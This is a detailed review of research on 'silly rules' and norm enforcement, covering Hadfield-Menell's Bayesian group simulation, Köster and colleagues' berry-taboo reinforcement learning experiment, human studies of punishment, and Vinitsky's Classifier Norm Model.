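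Dense groups fared much better when signals required few resources. At density 0.9, about 75 percent of groups still existed after 250 timesteps, and the average size was about 50. In the less dense groups that survived, most members left before group size stabilized.

These figures show only limited success, because a group counts as surviving if it has at least two members left. Even at density 0.9, a quarter of the groups disappeared and about half of all members quit, although nothing was wrong with enforcement. Members who quit could not return after the alarm had passed.

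Silly rules help here because they reduce the expected loss from waiting for better evidence. A member whose estimate has fallen to 0.4 might want to see ten more bystanders before deciding. At density 0, that takes ten important interactions, with an expected loss of 1 if the estimate is right, while at density 0.9 it takes about one, with an expected loss of 0.1. A punisher also loses c = 0.0005 per signal, which adds 0.005 over ten signals. The member of the dense group therefore loses little by waiting, and it will usually discover that the group is sound.

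The extra observations also make members less likely to stay misled by bad luck. If everyone stayed for ten timesteps, each member would make ten observations at density 0, and about 17 percent would wrongly estimate θ at less than one half. At density 0.9, each would make a hundred observations, and fewer than 2 percent would be wrong.

#### A real decline

In the last test, members start with the same weak belief, but the true share of punishers is only 0.4. Members who stay now lose 0.1 per timestep on average, so the researchers count a quick collapse as adaptability. With a signalling cost of 0.0005, most high-density groups collapsed within a few timesteps, while less dense groups took considerably longer.

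The belief update shows why. Suppose a member meets punishers in exactly the expected proportion, four in ten. After one timestep at density 0, it has made one observation, and its estimate is

(1.2 + 0.4) / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.53

At density 0.9, it has made ten observations, and its estimate is

(1.2 + 4) / (2 + 10) ≈ 0.43

Both members began at 0.6. The one in the dense group can now detect that membership is no longer worthwhile, while the other still estimates that it is.

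The estimate of 0.53 is an average. A single observation moves a member's estimate to either 0.73 or 0.40. The advantage of density is clearer over a longer period. If everyone stayed for ten timesteps, about 37 percent of members at density 0 would still believe that membership was worthwhile, compared with about 3 percent at density 0.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the decline with a loss of confidence, so new evidence could change members' estimates more easily. They did not test an unexpected decline in a confident group. The same arithmetic suggests that density would matter there too. A member that starts at 30:20 needs about 50 observations before its estimate falls to one half, which takes 50 timesteps at density 0 and five at density 0.9.

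### Whether silly rules reveal anything about important ones

All of this depends on an assumption about people. In the simulation, a punisher enforces every rule, so anyone who would object to a breach of the dress code would also step in to stop a theft. Köster and colleagues note that encounters in this model are idealised and that its abstract setup makes the connection between silly and important rules clear. (Their own experiment tests a different benefit, that silly rules give learning agents practice at punishing.)

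If the connection fails, silly rules can do harm. Suppose that enforcement of important rules falls to 0.4, while 60 percent of members go on enforcing the silly ones. A member that starts at 1.2:0.8 and treats all signals alike will, at density 0.9, make 90 silly and 10 important observations in ten timesteps. With expected counts, its estimate is then

(1.2 + 54 + 4) / (2 + 100) ≈ 0.58

At density 0, the member has made only the ten important observations, and its estimate is 0.43. It has less information than the member in the dense group, but it is right that membership isn't worthwhile. The member in the dense group keeps believing that membership is worthwhile, because most of what it sees has nothing to do with the rules that affect its welfare.

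The connection plausibly often holds among people. Hadfield gives an example in The Monkey Cage's *We're going to live in a world of bots* (2018). Many workplaces expect emails to have a friendly tone and a closing such as "best regards", and people who leave these out may be criticized. Colleagues can watch how others react to such small lapses and decide whether to stay for dealings with higher stakes. But Hadfield doesn't provide data on whether people who criticize bad manners also punish broken promises.

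Hadfield gives the example of an automated scheduling assistant that signs its emails with a human name and is always polite. Its politeness is a poor guide to whether the people in its organisation can be trusted. It adds apparent observations without adding information, like the silly signals in the calculation above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise the possibility that machines such as self-driving cars might ignore silly rules altogether, leaving people with fewer chances to see how bystanders behave. They ask whether this would weaken a group in the same way as a lower density, but they don't model it.

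They advise designers of AI systems to represent the two kinds of rule separately. Silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, while important rules tend to vary only for a reason, so a system that treats them alike will make bad predictions about unfamiliar groups. When it can't follow every rule, it may also cut back on all of them equally, even though people would rather it kept the important ones.

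### Cheap signals and honest signals

The simulation also assumes that signals are honest, so a non-punisher never pretends to be a punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support this by citing a model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in which signalling prevents non-punishers from free-riding. The signals in that model might be angry looks or harsh words. As Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* explains, they take fairly little effort, but enough that bluffing isn't worthwhile.

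These requirements conflict, because silly rules help a group only if signaling takes little from a member's payoff, which also makes signals easier to fake. In the real-decline test, a signal reduces the payoff by 0.0005, one two-thousandth of what a victim gains or loses in a single important interaction. The simulation can't test whether such a signal could stay honest, because members can't choose what to signal.

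### What the Awá arrows illustrate

To show what an outsider could get wrong, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching Awá men and keeps only the steps that help an arrow fly. It might use bright feathers, which Awá women use for headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals. The arrows would work but violate the group's norms.

The example only partly fits the simulation. Awá men spend hours on their arrows to follow the rules, but in the simulation members lose nothing by complying, and only outsiders have the chance to break rules. The variable c covers only the cost of signalling that one will punish. If the model included the hours of work, the benefit would have to be much larger to justify the practice.

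The ethnographers, Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010), explained the arrows differently in *Ontology of the self and material culture*. They found that neither function nor symbolism alone could account for them, and concluded that making and using arrows is part of what it means to be an Awá man. The craft persisted after contact with mainstream society in the 1970s, even as shotguns spread and many other Awá technologies disappeared. Its survival through this upheaval doesn't show that it helped the group survive, or that people used it to judge whether others would enforce more important rules.

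### Leaving a group is different from changing its rules

The simulation supports two conclusions about silly rules that impose little burden. They help a group keep more of its members when enforcement is sound but members doubt it, and they help members leave sooner when enforcement has broken down. Both effects occur because members learn about a single number faster, and both require signals that are reliable, impose little burden, and apply to important rules as well as silly ones.

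Groups in the simulation can't adopt better rules, because the rules are fixed. Non-punishers also can't become punishers, and those who quit can't return or start a new group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the real decline as a case where the ruleset "is no longer generating value for group members", but the rules are as useful as ever and there are just too few people to enforce them.

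Later accounts have overstated the result. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, a report on a talk Hadfield gave in September 2020, attributes it to experiments in multiagent reinforcement learning, although the simulation used Bayesian agents. The report says that groups with silly rules withstand disruptions more easily, notice shifts in the equilibrium sooner and can "adapt to new situations better". The first two claims match what the Bayesian agents did, but the third goes further if it means finding new ways to cooperate. The agents learn only about the share of punishers, so they could not notice if an important rule stopped protecting anyone while members went on enforcing it.

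## Learning to punish and to comply in the berry experiment, 2020–2022

The agents in the 2018 simulation knew the rules of their group and lacked only one number, the share of punishers. In the berry experiment, agents begin with no knowledge of their world and must learn by trial and error how to gather food, how to punish and what to avoid. Köster and colleagues released a first version of the study in January 2020. Two years later, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the full account in PNAS as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

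The experiment compares groups with no rules to groups with a single rule, a taboo on a poisonous berry. Another condition adds a taboo on a harmless berry to measure the effect of a silly rule.

### Berries, poison and marks

Each episode places eight agents in a rectangular world of 33 by 12 squares for 1,000 steps. The researchers draw the eight at random from a population of twelve, so an agent meets different combinations of neighbours across episodes. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 pixels centred on itself, in which every object is a single coloured pixel. On each step it can move, turn, or fire a beam at a nearby agent.

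Berries come in 24 colours, and eating one earns 4 points. They grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Eating one earns the usual points, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, and each berry then earns the agent only 1 point. The published rules mention no cure, so the poison seems to last until the episode ends. Agents cannot see who is poisoned, including themselves.

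In groups with the taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry immediately changes colour in the view of the other agents, but does not see this mark itself. An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), explains that seeing its own mark would trivially solve the agent's credit-assignment problem, since its colour would change at the moment it ate the wrong berry. The PNAS paper gives a different reason, that a norm violation exists in the eyes of those who witness it.

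The payoff from the beam depends on whether the target has a mark:

| Target of the beam | Shooter | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A shooter also loses 20 points for firing at a marked agent, but collects the 35 that the target loses. The hit then removes the mark. In groups without a rule, nobody is ever marked, so the shooter loses 20 points on every hit.

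### What the agents discover and what the designers supply

The agents receive only pixels and rewards. For the taboo to work, they have to discover several things:

- The beam takes points away from the agent it hits.
- A change of colour means that another agent is worth hitting.
- Hitting a marked agent gains points, while hitting anyone else loses them.
- Other agents fire at an agent that has recently eaten a pink berry.

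The agents must also learn to chase and aim at a moving target. The designers supplied everything else. They chose which berry is taboo, programmed the environment to mark any agent that eats it, and set the reward for punishing a marked agent.

The researchers used learning agents instead of game theory mainly to account for practical skill. In a DeepMind blog post that shares the paper's title, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) point out that a game-theoretic model reduces everything to a payoff matrix, a table of the results of each combination of choices. "Punish" is then a single choice that a player always carries out perfectly. In the berry world, an agent may try to earn the 15 points and fail because it shoots at the wrong neighbour or arrives too late. A modeller using game theory would have to add such mistakes as random noise, whereas in the berry world they result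 from the difficulty of the task and become rarer as agents practise.

### How the agents train

Each of the twelve agents has its own neural network, with the same design but its own random starting weights. A first set of layers picks out patterns in the pixels, two further layers of 64 units combine them, and a recurrent layer of 128 units keeps some memory of earlier steps. The network then outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return the agent can expect from its present situation, an arrangement called actor–critic. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if it leads to less.

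Training also includes a small bonus for choosing actions somewhat randomly. Without it, an agent that loses points on its first few hundred shots might stop firing the beam before it learns what a mark means.

Sixty-four copies of the world run in parallel, and each agent learns only from its own experience. The researchers followed populations for about a billion steps per agent, or roughly a million episodes. They trained 15 separate populations with the taboo and 5 without any rule. Their statistics treat each population as one data point because agents that train together influence one another.

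### When punishing pays

Let q be the share of an agent's hits that land on marked agents. The average gain from a hit is

15q − 20(1 − q) = 35q − 20

which is positive only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. An agent that fires without looking hits marked agents roughly in proportion to their numbers. Unless most of its neighbours have marks, it does better to leave the beam alone. To profit from punishing, it has to tell marked agents from unmarked ones.

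Chasing a violator also takes time that the agent could spend eating. A net gain of 15 points equals what a healthy agent gets from nearly four berries, or a poisoned one from 15. Punishing is therefore most rewarding relative to foraging when poisoning is common in the group, as it is before agents learn to avoid pink berries.

Because a hit removes the mark, only the first agent to punish a violation is rewarded. An agent that fires a moment later hits an unmarked target and loses 20 points. This reverses the second-order free-rider problem, since each agent gains more by punishing a violation itself than by leaving the punishment to others.

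Punishment always lowers the group's collective return in the short run. Even a correct hit takes away 20 points, the value of five healthy berries, and it can't undo poisoning that has already happened. It benefits the group only if the target, or an agent in a later episode, learns to avoid pink berries. Since a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry, the group recovers the 20 points once the hit has prevented that loss on about seven berries.

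### When complying pays

Eating a harmless berry that is under a taboo earns an agent 4 points, but the agent loses 35 if another agent punishes it. If the probability of punishment is p, the average result is 4 − 35p, which is negative when p exceeds 4/35, or about 11 percent. Punishment can therefore deter even when most violations go unpunished. The true threshold is probably lower, because other berries are plentiful and an agent gives up little by moving on to the next one. A poisoned agent would get only 1 point from the berry, so its threshold is about 3 percent.

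Delay has the opposite effect. The agents use a discount factor of 0.99, so a loss counts for about 90 percent of its size if it comes 10 steps later and 61 percent if it comes 50 steps later. If punishment took 50 steps to arrive, a healthy agent would do better to avoid the berry only if p exceeded about 19 percent.

The poisonous berry also causes a second, large loss through the poison itself. Suppose a healthy agent eats a berry every ten steps and eats its first pink one halfway through the episode, at step 500. The poison takes effect at step 600 and takes 3 points from each of the next 40 berries, a total of 120. Discounted to the moment the agent eats the pink berry, the loss is about 11 points, still nearly three times what the berry earns. An agent that knew what pink berries do would avoid them without any taboo, but their effect is difficult to learn.

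### Without a rule, agents never learn to avoid the poison

Agents in groups without a rule did not learn to avoid poisonous berries. The share of time they spent poisoned never fell during training. Köster and colleagues conclude that the credit-assignment problem is too hard in this condition. By the time an agent's rewards drop, it has eaten many other berries and met several other agents, and any of these events could be the cause.

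Two features of the design probably make the problem harder. First, only the first pink berry of an episode does any harm. An agent that is already poisoned loses nothing more by eating another, so pink berries then seem as good as blue ones, and the agent gets at most one informative experience per episode. Second, pink is one of 24 colours. If all were equally common and agents chose among them at random, an agent would eat its first pink berry after about 24 berries on average.

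The learning algorithm also processes experience in stretches of 100 steps, the same length as the poison's delay. A stretch in which the agent eats the harmful berry therefore ends before the rewards drop. The agent can link the berry to the drop only indirectly, if its network retains information about the berry and learns to predict a lower return afterwards.

The taboo makes it easier to learn to avoid pink berries. An agent that eats one can lose 35 points within a few steps, before it has done much else that might explain the loss. It can lose another 35 for the next pink berry, even if it is already poisoned. Groups with the taboo soon spent less time poisoned than groups without a rule. After the initial period of learning, their collective return was also higher, even counting the points lost through punishment.

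### Enforcement comes before compliance

In groups with the taboo, behaviour changed in a regular order.

At first agents fire at random and often hit neighbours who have done nothing wrong. These hits are the first thing to become rare, and the collective return rises quickly as they do, since each one takes 55 points from the group. They decline fastest in groups without a rule, where every hit loses points and an agent only needs to learn not to fire. Where some targets have marks, a few random shots earn points, so the agent has to learn when to fire.

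Next, correct punishment increases strongly. Agents get better at spotting a marked neighbour and reaching it in time, and violators spend a smaller share of their time marked. On its own, this decline could mean either that agents break the taboo less often or that they break it just as often and their neighbours punish them sooner.

The number of pink berries eaten shows that agents do begin to comply. Violations later fall, and correct punishments fall with them because the punishers have fewer targets. This decline in punishment does not mean that enforcement has weakened. An observer who saw only the end of training would see little punishment and little poisoning, and might wrongly conclude that punishment had not helped reduce poisoning.

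This order follows from the incentives. Nothing in the environment except punishment leads agents to avoid pink berries, as the groups without a rule show, so compliance can't begin until other agents can punish competently enough to make eating the berries risky. When punishers are clumsy, many violations go unpunished and others are punished only after a long delay, both of which slow trial-and-error learning.

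Differences between populations suggest the same. Among the 15 populations with the taboo, those that punished more during the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned during the second fifth. The correlation was strong (−0.79), but it does not prove that early punishment caused the later avoidance, because some populations may have learned everything faster, including how to punish. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of agents in a group is too entangled to separate cause from effect, so they also tested single agents in isolation.

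### Some rules are harder to learn from punishment

Once an agent has learned to associate pink berries with a bad outcome, they are easy to avoid because their colour never changes and the agent sees it before eating. Many human rules concern things that are less visible, such as whose turn it is.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rules in *NormGym*. They placed a newcomer in settings such as a café, where it had to run an errand without breaking a hidden rule. Software detected and penalised every violation immediately, so no agent had to learn to punish. The researchers trained two types of reinforcement learner from scratch on each of 50 rules. On the layouts used in training, one type finished its errands without a violation in only 8 percent of tests, and the other in only 12.7 percent.

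Nearly all the successes involved rules about which places an agent may enter, the closest counterpart to a taboo on one colour of berry. One type of learner succeeded in 33 percent of tests with such rules and the other in 44 percent. Neither succeeded with rules about when and how an agent moves, or with rules about queueing. Penalties also interfered with the errands. The simpler learner achieved all of its goals when trained without penalties, but only about 11 percent when trained with them.

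These agents trained for a million steps, about a thousandth as many as the berry agents, which may explain some of the difference. The pattern across types of rule is harder to explain this way, because training was equally long for every type. That pattern suggests that swift and certain punishment is not enough when an agent cannot easily see what distinguishes a violation from permitted behaviour.

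### The designers paid for the punishment

One objection to the berry experiment is that agents punish violators because the environment rewards them for it. Köster and colleagues accept this. They write that they supplied both "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing and the classification of what to punish, and that they have not proved that punishment will evolve. In the 2021 manuscript, they call it a clear limitation that the norms themselves do not emerge in the experiment. Vinitsky and colleagues, including Köster and Leibo, describe the classifier as "hand-crafted".

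The researchers set the rules themselves so that they could vary them between conditions and measure the effect on learning. If the agents had also invented the rules, it would have been difficult to tell whether a group did badly because it enforced its rules poorly or because it had poor rules.

The punisher's reward of 35 points, taken from the violator, also resembles a practice in medieval Iceland, where the community declared certain violators outlaws and any citizen could then take their property. Alternatively, the reward can stand for the satisfaction people get from punishing wrongdoers. Köster and colleagues interpret the loss for hitting an unmarked agent as a substitute for the disapproval that people would face for punishing the innocent. Without that loss, agents would have too much incentive to fire at everyone.

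The objection that the environment rewards punishment is weaker against the findings on compliance. The designers programmed no penalty for eating a pink berry except the poison, which agents could not learn to avoid on their own. A violator loses 35 points only if another agent has learned to find it and hit it. The agents therefore produce the deterrence themselves, although the designers gave them the incentive to punish.

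*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* reports a direct test of how much the reward for punishing matters. Populations of five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents could give up 10 points to punish a defector. In one version, the punisher got 7 points back, a net loss of 3. In the other, which the researchers modelled on the berry experiment, it got 12 back, a net gain of 2.

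Every type of population learned to cooperate when punishing a defector brought a net gain, but none did when it brought a net loss, because the agents did not learn to punish. Punishing a defector also improved an agent's reputation, and in some populations agents could use reputations to choose their partners. A good reputation could in principle have made up for the 3 points by attracting better partners, but the agents did not learn to punish for that reason. The result suggests that these learners need an immediate net gain from punishing, though it can be small, since 2 points was enough.

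The same paper criticises the berry experiment for not including a social dilemma, in which each individual's best choice is bad for the group. Berries are abundant, and the taboo mainly protects the agent that keeps it. The paper also objects that Köster and colleagues tried only one population size, twelve agents, although it mentions another study in which third-party punishment promoted cooperation among up to 128 agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Köster and colleagues themselves say that twelve agents are too few to represent a human society.

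Köster and colleagues also suggest two ways a reward for punishing might arise. People may have begun by helping a victim retaliate and receiving something from the victim in return. Or a group may punish those who fail to punish. The researchers expect that agents would learn to do this too if the environment marked any agent that saw a violation and did not punish it. But the designers would then be rewarding this second kind of punishment as well. Otherwise, agents would need some other reason to punish bystanders, and a further reason to punish those who failed to punish bystanders.

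## The effect of adding a pointless taboo, 2020–2022

The third condition of the berry experiment keeps the taboo on the poisonous pink berry and adds a taboo on a harmless berry of another colour. An agent that eats either berry gets the same mark, and a neighbour that hits a marked agent gains 15 points. An agent can't tell which rule is important and which is silly unless it has learned what the poison does. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with both taboos and compared them with the 15 that had only the taboo on pink berries.

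The second taboo can raise the collective return only by making agents better at avoiding pink berries, because its direct effects are losses. Agents that obey it give up one of the 23 harmless colours. That is about 4 percent of the safe food if all colours are equally common, though berries grow back so fast that the real loss is probably smaller. Each time an agent punishes another for breaking this taboo, the group loses 20 points. But better avoidance of pink berries can save many points. The agent in the earlier example that became poisoned at step 600 lost 120 points by the end of the episode, so preventing one such case offsets six punishments.

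### Why a second taboo might help

Köster and colleagues propose that a second taboo makes agents better at enforcing both rules because it gives them more violations to practise on. Punishing takes the same steps whatever the neighbour ate: the agent has to notice the mark, chase the neighbour, aim and fire. Compliance has to be learned separately for each rule, because an agent that has learned to leave pink berries alone has learned nothing about other colours.

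Several steps lead from there to less poisoning:

1. With two forbidden colours, agents that eat at random pick up marks more often.
2. More shots land on marked agents, so agents discover sooner that these hits pay, and they get more practice.
3. Violators lose points more reliably and sooner after eating.
4. Agents can connect a swift, reliable loss with the berry that caused it, so they stop eating pink berries earlier in training.

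Some made-up numbers illustrate the second step. Suppose that early in training 15 percent of an agent's neighbours have marks under one taboo, and 30 percent under two. An agent that fires at neighbours whether or not they are marked loses an average of 14.75 points per hit with one taboo and 9.5 with two. It still loses points with two taboos, but twice as many of its hits bring the reward from which it learns what the mark means.

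The second taboo also makes the task harder. Agents must learn to avoid two colours, and a loss after a meal could result from breaking either taboo. This added difficulty could easily have outweighed the benefit of the practice.

This benefit, extra practice at punishing, differs from the one in the 2018 simulation, where silly rules helped members estimate how many others would punish. In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues call the berry agents' problem more fundamental because the agents must first learn what punishing does. Extra practice should stop helping once everyone is skilled, while information about the neighbours should be useful whenever there is reason to doubt them.

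Researchers already had other explanations for pointless rules. Customs of dress or diet can be an easy way to signal group membership. A society that hands down a great deal of knowledge nobody fully understands will also hand down some useless rules. Köster and colleagues accept that both explain part of the phenomenon, but doubt that they explain why silly rules are so abundant, since a society could save effort by keeping only a few. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it adds only one silly rule to one important rule. Forbidding more berries would provide more practice but also take away more food, and the experiment doesn't identify the point at which the loss would outweigh the benefit.

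### Better results in the middle of training

At first, the populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than those with one taboo, as one would expect with twice as many forbidden colours. Both totals then fell faster in the populations with two taboos and were lower late in training. By then, agents with two taboos also spent less time poisoned.

The effect on collective return was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods of about 100 million steps and compared the two sets of populations in each. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in three of the periods:

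| Period | Test statistic | p-value | Significant after correction for ten tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t(28) = 3.94 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Fifth | t(28) = 3.26 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Sixth | t(28) = 2.43 | 0.022 | No |

The correction guards against false positives, which become more likely with every additional test. With ten tests, it lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. (The 2021 manuscript gives the same statistics but numbers the periods inconsistently, starting with the third. The table follows the PNAS paper.)

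At its peak, the difference between the averages was large, at about 1.4 standard deviations (t = 3.94, with 15 populations on each side). The results for the fourth and fifth periods come from the same 30 populations at neighbouring stages of training, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

Avoiding poison did not guarantee a higher return, because an agent can avoid pink berries by barely moving, but then it eats little else. In a short conference paper on the experiment, Köster and colleagues suggest that the advantage in collective return may have disappeared partly because of this clumsy avoidance and partly because of the burden of maintaining a rule that serves no material purpose. The 2021 manuscript calls these drawbacks a "strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

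Agents with two taboos get extra practice at punishing only until they commit fewer violations than agents with one taboo. After that, they have fewer chances to punish. The silly rule therefore helps agents learn enforcement faster, but it isn't clear that it keeps them using the skill afterwards.

### Relapses and harder worlds

The first version of the study, from January 2020, includes results that the PNAS paper leaves out. In it, Köster and colleagues report that agents that had learned to spare unmarked neighbours went back to punishing indiscriminately, but only in populations with one taboo.

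This result suggests that a second taboo can make enforcement more stable as well as quicker to learn. Agents that meet more marked neighbours may learn more clearly which hits earn a reward. But the relapses arose from the learning process itself, with no change in the environment, so they provide little evidence of how a group would cope with an outside shock.

Köster and colleagues also varied the number of agents, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison takes effect. According to the conference paper's summary of the results, the silly rule helped more in larger groups, with more berry types and with longer delays. More berry types and longer delays make it harder to work out which berry caused the harm, so agents depend more on punishment to learn what to avoid. Larger groups were also more crowded, so agents had less distance to cover to reach a marked agent and each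 saw more violations.

In the preprint's fuller results, the variations had statistically significant effects, but the benefit did not consistently grow as the groups got larger or the problem got harder. It is therefore risky to extrapolate from a dozen agents to a village, let alone a country.

### Testing agents alone

An agent in a group may eat few pink berries because its neighbours ate them first, or because it is busy chasing violators. To test what each agent had learned, Köster and colleagues copied agents at 20 evenly spaced points in training and put each copy in a small room with only one object: a pink berry, the harmless forbidden berry, one of four ordinary berries or a marked agent.

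A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or fired at the marked agent, or after 30 steps. The agents did not learn during the trials. The researchers ran each trial 20 times, averaged the results over the twelve agents in a population, and treated a shorter time as a sign of a stronger inclination. The ordinary berries are a useful comparison because an agent that was merely slow would also take a long time to reach them.

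Agents trained with one or two taboos learned to avoid the pink berry, while agents trained with none did not. Agents trained with two taboos also avoided the harmless forbidden berry, even though no other agent was in the room to punish them. This suggests they had learned to avoid the colour itself, rather than to obey the taboo only when another agent was near. They also avoided the pink berry more strongly than agents trained with one taboo and punished the marked agent more readily.

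The researchers also checked whether early punishment went with later avoidance in populations with two taboos and in the single-agent tests. In those tests, they measured how readily agents ate the pink berry instead of how long they spent poisoned:

| Where they measured it | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | r = −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | r = −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| Alone in a room | r = −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | r = −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

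The correlations are strong with one taboo, but neither is statistically significant with two. The published group correlation for two taboos is weaker than the −0.50 (p = 0.057) in the 2021 manuscript.

Köster and colleagues point out that the populations with two taboos punished much more at first and were poisoned much less later. In the single-agent tests, these populations all fell within a narrow range of high punishment and low interest in pink berries, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The sample is also small. With 15 populations, a measured correlation of −0.39 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to +0.15, a range that includes both a strong relationship and none at all.

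### Is practice the reason?

The researchers decided which populations got the second taboo, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference in poisoning and in collective return. There is weaker evidence that it did so by giving agents practice at punishing, because that evidence rests largely on the correlations with early punishment. Testing agents alone doesn't rule out that some populations learned everything faster.

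Besides giving agents more practice, a second taboo makes those that eat at random lose points to punishment more often, so they have more chances to learn that a berry's colour matters. In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues mention that agents learn more about both what punishers gain and what violators lose. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of learning contributes.

An experiment could separate these explanations by taking skilled punishers from both kinds of population, stopping their learning, and placing untrained agents among them. If the rules were the same in both groups and the newcomers learned to avoid pink berries faster among punishers trained with two taboos, better enforcement would be the likely reason.

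The design guarantees that enforcement carries over from one rule to the other, because the environment gives both kinds of violator the same mark. A punisher never has to know what its target did, whereas people usually do. Someone who is good at confronting queue-jumpers may fail to notice a breach of table manners in an unfamiliar country. Approaching a violator and delivering the sanction may be general skills, but recognising the violation is specific to the rule, just as compliance is.

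It is also unclear how much practice human punishment requires. Köster and colleagues suggest that their beam can stand for criticism, mockery or even a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed. This reading applies the model to more of human life, but it weakens the comparison with a skill that takes agents hundreds of millions of steps to learn, because raising an eyebrow is easy and only knowing when to do it is hard.

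There appears to be no independent replication of the practice effect. Recent papers that cite it use silly rules for another purpose. Li and colleagues and *Reading the Room* both test whether language models can learn a community's hidden rules, and they make the rules arbitrary so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge. In *Reading the Room*, for example, a community may expect its members to write "brimble" instead of "because". But in both studies the sanctions work from the start, so neither can show whether a silly rule would help agents learn to punish.

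### Human evidence on punishment and new violations

A study of people offers some support for the idea that enforcement is general. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) gave 314 adults in Quebec 17 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing in a daycare. For each, participants chose whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them or make a derogatory remark.

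Participants then read 22 new descriptions, guessed how someone else had reacted to each, and saw that person's answer. The researchers selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same type of punishment: gossip for one group of participants, avoidance for another and confrontation for a third. Afterwards, everyone returned to the original 17 descriptions.

Among participants who had seen mostly gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in each of the other groups. Participants who had seen mostly avoidance or mostly confrontation also became more likely to choose that response, but the increases were smaller (1.2 to 2.7 percent for avoidance and 1.0 to 1.6 percent for confrontation), and each was significantly larger than the increase in only one of the two comparison groups. Participants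 judged different violations from those they had watched people react to, so they had learned something about punishment that carried over to new violations.

Participants changed how they would punish the behaviour, but their ratings of how inappropriate it was did not change overall. This fits the distinction Köster and colleagues draw between enforcement and the content of rules.

But the study doesn't test the practice account, because participants learned by watching others, and what they learned was which punishment to choose, not how to carry it out well. Their choices were hypothetical, and 293 of the 314 participants identified as women. All three groups saw others punish in 19 of the 22 cases. Without a group that saw people mostly do nothing, it is hard to tell how much of the general rise in punishment came from watching others.

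Evidence about compliance is mixed. The American Economic Association describes an experiment by Engl and colleagues (2021) in which an institution enforced a minimum contribution to a public good. The requirement had spillover effects on people's willingness to cooperate, mostly by leading them to contribute more, but it did not make them more trusting in later games. The benefits of enforcing one rule may therefore spread to similar situations but not to every kind of social behaviour.

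Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) found in *Why people follow rules* that 55 to 70 percent of participants followed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, even though they were alone and anonymous and nobody enforced it. This is a problem for the practice account, in which a silly rule helps because agents break it. If most people obey such a rule from the start, their neighbours get less practice at punishing violations. The rest may still break it often enough to matter, but the berry agents start with no tendency to follow rules, so the effect is probably larger among them than among people.

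Children may also learn in a different order from the agents. The agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to comply, whereas according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, early enforcement in children builds on early compliance. The proposed explanation is that people tend to like familiar behaviour and find unexpected behaviour unpleasant, so they are friendlier to those who do what is usual. A child who reacts this way needs little practice at punishing but must have seen what people normally do.

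### Would the practice help when circumstances change?

In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues hypothesise that learning to follow and maintain norms "can assist agents in adapting to variation in the environment". They had made the same suggestion in the 2020 preprint, but the PNAS paper omits it. The berry experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, because pink berries are poisonous throughout and the taboos never change. The experiments with different group sizes, berry types and delays compare how well agents learn in different environments, but they don't change the environment of agents that are already trained.

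Hadfield makes a similar argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*. Hadfield says that once agents have learned to enforce rules, the group can put that ability to new uses. The group might discover that yellow berries also cause problems, or that they are rare and need protection from overharvesting.

The practice account gives some reason to expect this to work. If the environment started marking agents that ate yellow berries, skilled punishers could respond at once because they would already know how to chase and hit a marked neighbour. Each agent would still have to learn to avoid yellow berries, but among competent enforcers. But if pink berries became harmless at the same time, the same enforcers would keep punishing agents that ate them for as long as the environment marked those agents. Skill at enforcement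 doesn't help a group notice that a rule has become useless, and the agents in this experiment couldn't change the rules even if they noticed.

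## Norms that emerge from the agents' own sanctions, 2021–2023

In the berry experiment, the researchers decided which berries were taboo, and the environment marked any agent that ate one. In a study released in 2021 and published in 2023, Vinitsky and colleagues instead had agents start with no rule. In their design, the Classifier Norm Model, each agent watches whom the others punish, learns to predict what the group will punish, and receives a small internal reward for punishing the same things.

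The agents' motive to punish is still built in, so the experiment can't show how that motive arises. But the content of the norm isn't fixed in advance. Nothing in the environment labels an act as wrong, and an act becomes a violation only because agents have punished similar acts before.

### Learning what the group punishes

Agents punish with a short-range beam. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever it can fire and another agent is in range. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives a record of every such opportunity in the group, showing who could have hit whom, what the potential shooter saw just beforehand, and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a shared database of occasions when one driver honked at another. Unlike in some of the earlier methods, agents don't need to know one another's rewards or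 policies.

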